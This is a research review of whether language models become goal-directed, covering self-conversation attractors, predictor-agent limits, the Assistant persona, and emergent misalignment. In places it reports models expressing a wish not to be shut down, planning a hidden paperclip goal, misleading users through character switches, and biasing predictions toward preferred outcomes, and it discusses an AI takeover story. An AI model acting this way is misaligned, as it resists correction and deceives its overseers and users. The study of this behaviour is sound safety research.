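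Assistants settle into interesting patterns when they talk to each other or to themselves. Nautilus' *This Is What Happens When AI Talks to Itself* reports that when Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, they ended up exchanging expressions of bliss, Sanskrit and emojis. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and another company's model, Kimi K2, that moved from the nature of consciousness to "consciousness giggling at itself". In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, one model ended up repeating to itself that grades are local because a different gym has a different scale.

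These end states seem to depend more on the model than on the topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven language models debate 20 controversial topics. When a model debated itself, the conversation moved towards an end region specific to the model rather than the topic. Debates between different models usually ended somewhere between those models' end regions.

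The end states also differ between model versions. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online copy of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long. The most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%).

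Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that a bias barely noticeable in a single answer grows when a model keeps building on its own output. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a topic takes up 1% of the first turn and its share is multiplied by 1.12 each turn, it will take up about 30% after 30 turns. This can happen without any part of the model having that topic as a goal.

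Conversations that end up in the same place from many starting points are weak evidence of an agent, because a ball rolling into a valley does the same. Better evidence would be a conversation that reached the same end by a new route after someone blocked the usual one, for instance by banning the words it relied on. The reports support Kralisch's guess only weakly: assistants keep recognisable personalities when left alone, but those personalities could come from their further training.

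### Why predictors make poor agents

One can turn a predictor into an agent by having it predict what a successful agent would do next and then taking that action. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can go wrong even if the predictions are perfect.

The first example is a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise. She buys before rises and sells before falls, so she always makes a profit. A predictor that sees her trades but not what she knows will learn, correctly, that her purchases lead to profits. When it generates its own trades, it buys or sells at random, treats each purchase as evidence that the share will rise, and forecasts a profit every time, but is right only half the time. Similarly, a language model that guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper may then treat that guess as evidence and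 repeat the claim with confidence.

The other problem concerns an agent's future moves. In a card game with three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds win for certain, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, the share of winners who began with a diamond is

$$p(\diamondsuit \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13.$$

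A predictor asked for a winner's first move will therefore usually play a heart. A diamond would be better, because the predictor would then pick two more, but it forecasts the later moves of the random players in its data instead of its own.

Retraining the predictor on its own winning games corrects this. After the first step, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond:

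| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 50% | 37.5% |
| Predictor asked for a winner's moves | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal strategy in games of this type, provided that the predictor initially gives every move some probability. They also tested it on noughts and crosses, using a small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games. When asked to win, the transformer scored 0.71 on average going first against a random opponent, and two rounds of retraining raised this to 0.83. Their measure of the mismatch between the predictor's forecasts and its own play did not fall steadily, but the theory guarantees a fall only in the limit.

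In another experiment, the predictor had to open a padlock after watching experts who knew part of the code that the predictor could not learn. Retraining it on its own attempts cut its false confidence that it had succeeded to about an eighth of the previous level, but its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

These results count against the idea that learning to predict agents is enough to produce a capable agent. They also show a fairly direct route from prediction to goal-directed behaviour. The card player still learns by prediction, but its trainers select the games it learns from based on whether they ended in a win. Its moves come to depend on where its own later moves will lead, which was not true of the original predictor.

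### The assistant as a character

Developers train assistants on the assistants' own outputs, so assistants are the most important test of what happens to a predictor's models of agents. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks and colleagues, proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, an assistant's goals belong mainly to this simulated character.

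The first half of the proposal resembles the argument for goal variables. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Because these persist, inferring them early helps a model predict the rest of that speaker's text.

Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm humans. We would expect this if training in effect shifts a model toward the sort of person who would write such code. Models trained on nearly the same answers to requests that explicitly asked for insecure code did not become malicious in general, presumably because the code no longer implied anything bad about its writer.

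*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the link between the Assistant and other characters more directly by training a model only on third-person stories about human characters. The stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant, but it still took on traits from the characters. For example, if helpful, friendly characters talked about crows in response to a certain trigger, so did the Assistant. In one output, it said it did not want to be shut down.

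Evidence also comes from inside the models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 roles, including an editor and a jester. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant lies at one end of a direction in these activations, close to helpful human professionals, and pushing a model's activations toward the other end seems to make it stop identifying as an AI. The same direction exists in the base versions of the models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

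This is good evidence of reuse, but the further training reused a description of a character. Hubinger and colleagues worried about the reuse of long-term planning, which these experiments did not test. Marks and colleagues add that current methods may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would exaggerate how much of a model is reused.

Even if all of an assistant's goals belong to a character, they may not be the goals its developers wanted. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that an Assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may value things that nobody intended. Some of those speakers are fictional AIs. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI.

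The writer Gwern Branwen has imagined a model that concludes it is the superintelligence in a story about an AI takeover and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human knows how to carry out a takeover, so a human author could describe one only in outline, and a model imitating that author could do no more. This argument doesn't apply to crimes that people know how to commit.

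### What training on reward adds

Further training does more than select a character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) notes that some assistants can recognise text they wrote earlier, while base models can't. It interprets this as recognition of the Assistant's style, so the self the model recognises would be the character. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which under 1% of a model's features were new after further training. Many such features concern behaviour specific to assistants, such as refusing requests.

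Reinforcement learning could in principle create goals that belong to no character. Networks that started from random parameters have used it to learn chess and Go at a superhuman level, without human examples to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect more of this training to allow new goals to form in language models too. However, they did not have the impression that characters became a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when this training grew substantially.

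Such a goal might require only a simple mechanism. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn to switch characters until it finds one the user likes, even if none of the characters care about engagement. If they train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could simulate a well-informed character who lies, or switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. If it switches, the system misleads the user even though no character is lying.

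The most striking evidence that an assistant's network is no longer a pure predictor comes from an experiment by Marks and colleagues. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and set a question about dice if it lands heads, or request a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result, so the network has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants, which also swapped the sides of the coin, it tended to favour the task that the Assistant preferred. The base model typically gave each side about 50%. On a fair coin, the assistant's two probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, would give an average loss of about 3.2 bits per toss, compared with one bit for a 50/50 forecast.

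We would expect a goal-directed predictor to shift its predictions away from the most accurate ones and toward outcomes it prefers. But Marks and colleagues also suggest that the Assistant's preferences may influence the words predicted for other characters, or that the network has learned to predict conversations that go well for the Assistant. Researchers could help separate these explanations by varying whether the prediction can affect what happens next, for example by saying that the message comes from an old transcript that no assistant will ever answer. The bias toward heads should then shrink if the network was favouring heads to avoid the second task, but stay about the same if it had learned to predict conversations that go well for the Assistant.
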